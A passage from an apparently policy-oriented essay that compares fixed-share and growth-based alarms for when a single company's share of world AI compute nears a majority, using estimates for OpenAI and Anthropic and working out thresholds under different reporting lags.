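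An alarm could instead combine share and growth, and go off when the projected time to a majority falls below the time needed to respond. Fast-growing actors would then set it off at a lower share than slow-growing ones, and the warning time would be about the same for each. But growth is hard to measure. With a two-year response, an eight-month lag and world compute growing 3x, OpenAI would set off the alarm at a 17% share using the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates of its 2025 growth, but at 42% using the lower (own calculation). Any company close to setting off the alarm would argue for the method that allowed it a larger share.

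A fixed line avoids that argument, but analysts still have to decide which compute counts as the actor's. Counting the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, which equals about nine months of growth in its share at 4x and 3x (own calculation). Epoch AI notes that OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from those services after it renegotiated its deal with Microsoft in April 2026, which weakens the case for counting them. A law would have to settle such questions before any actor approached the line.

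The two kinds of alarm work better in sequence than as alternatives. An actor that passes a low fixed share could be required to report its capacity every quarter, which is a small burden if it never gets close to half. The growth test could then be applied to the actor's own figures, instead of outside guesses, to decide on stronger measures.

Companies can report quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* included Anthropic's spending for July to September 2026 by mid-November, about six weeks after the quarter ended. If capacity figures came out every quarter with the same lag, the threshold would have to be 29% to guarantee 18 months for a response, allowing for an actor that crossed it just after a reporting date. With one estimate a year and an eight-month lag, the threshold would have to be 20% (own calculation).
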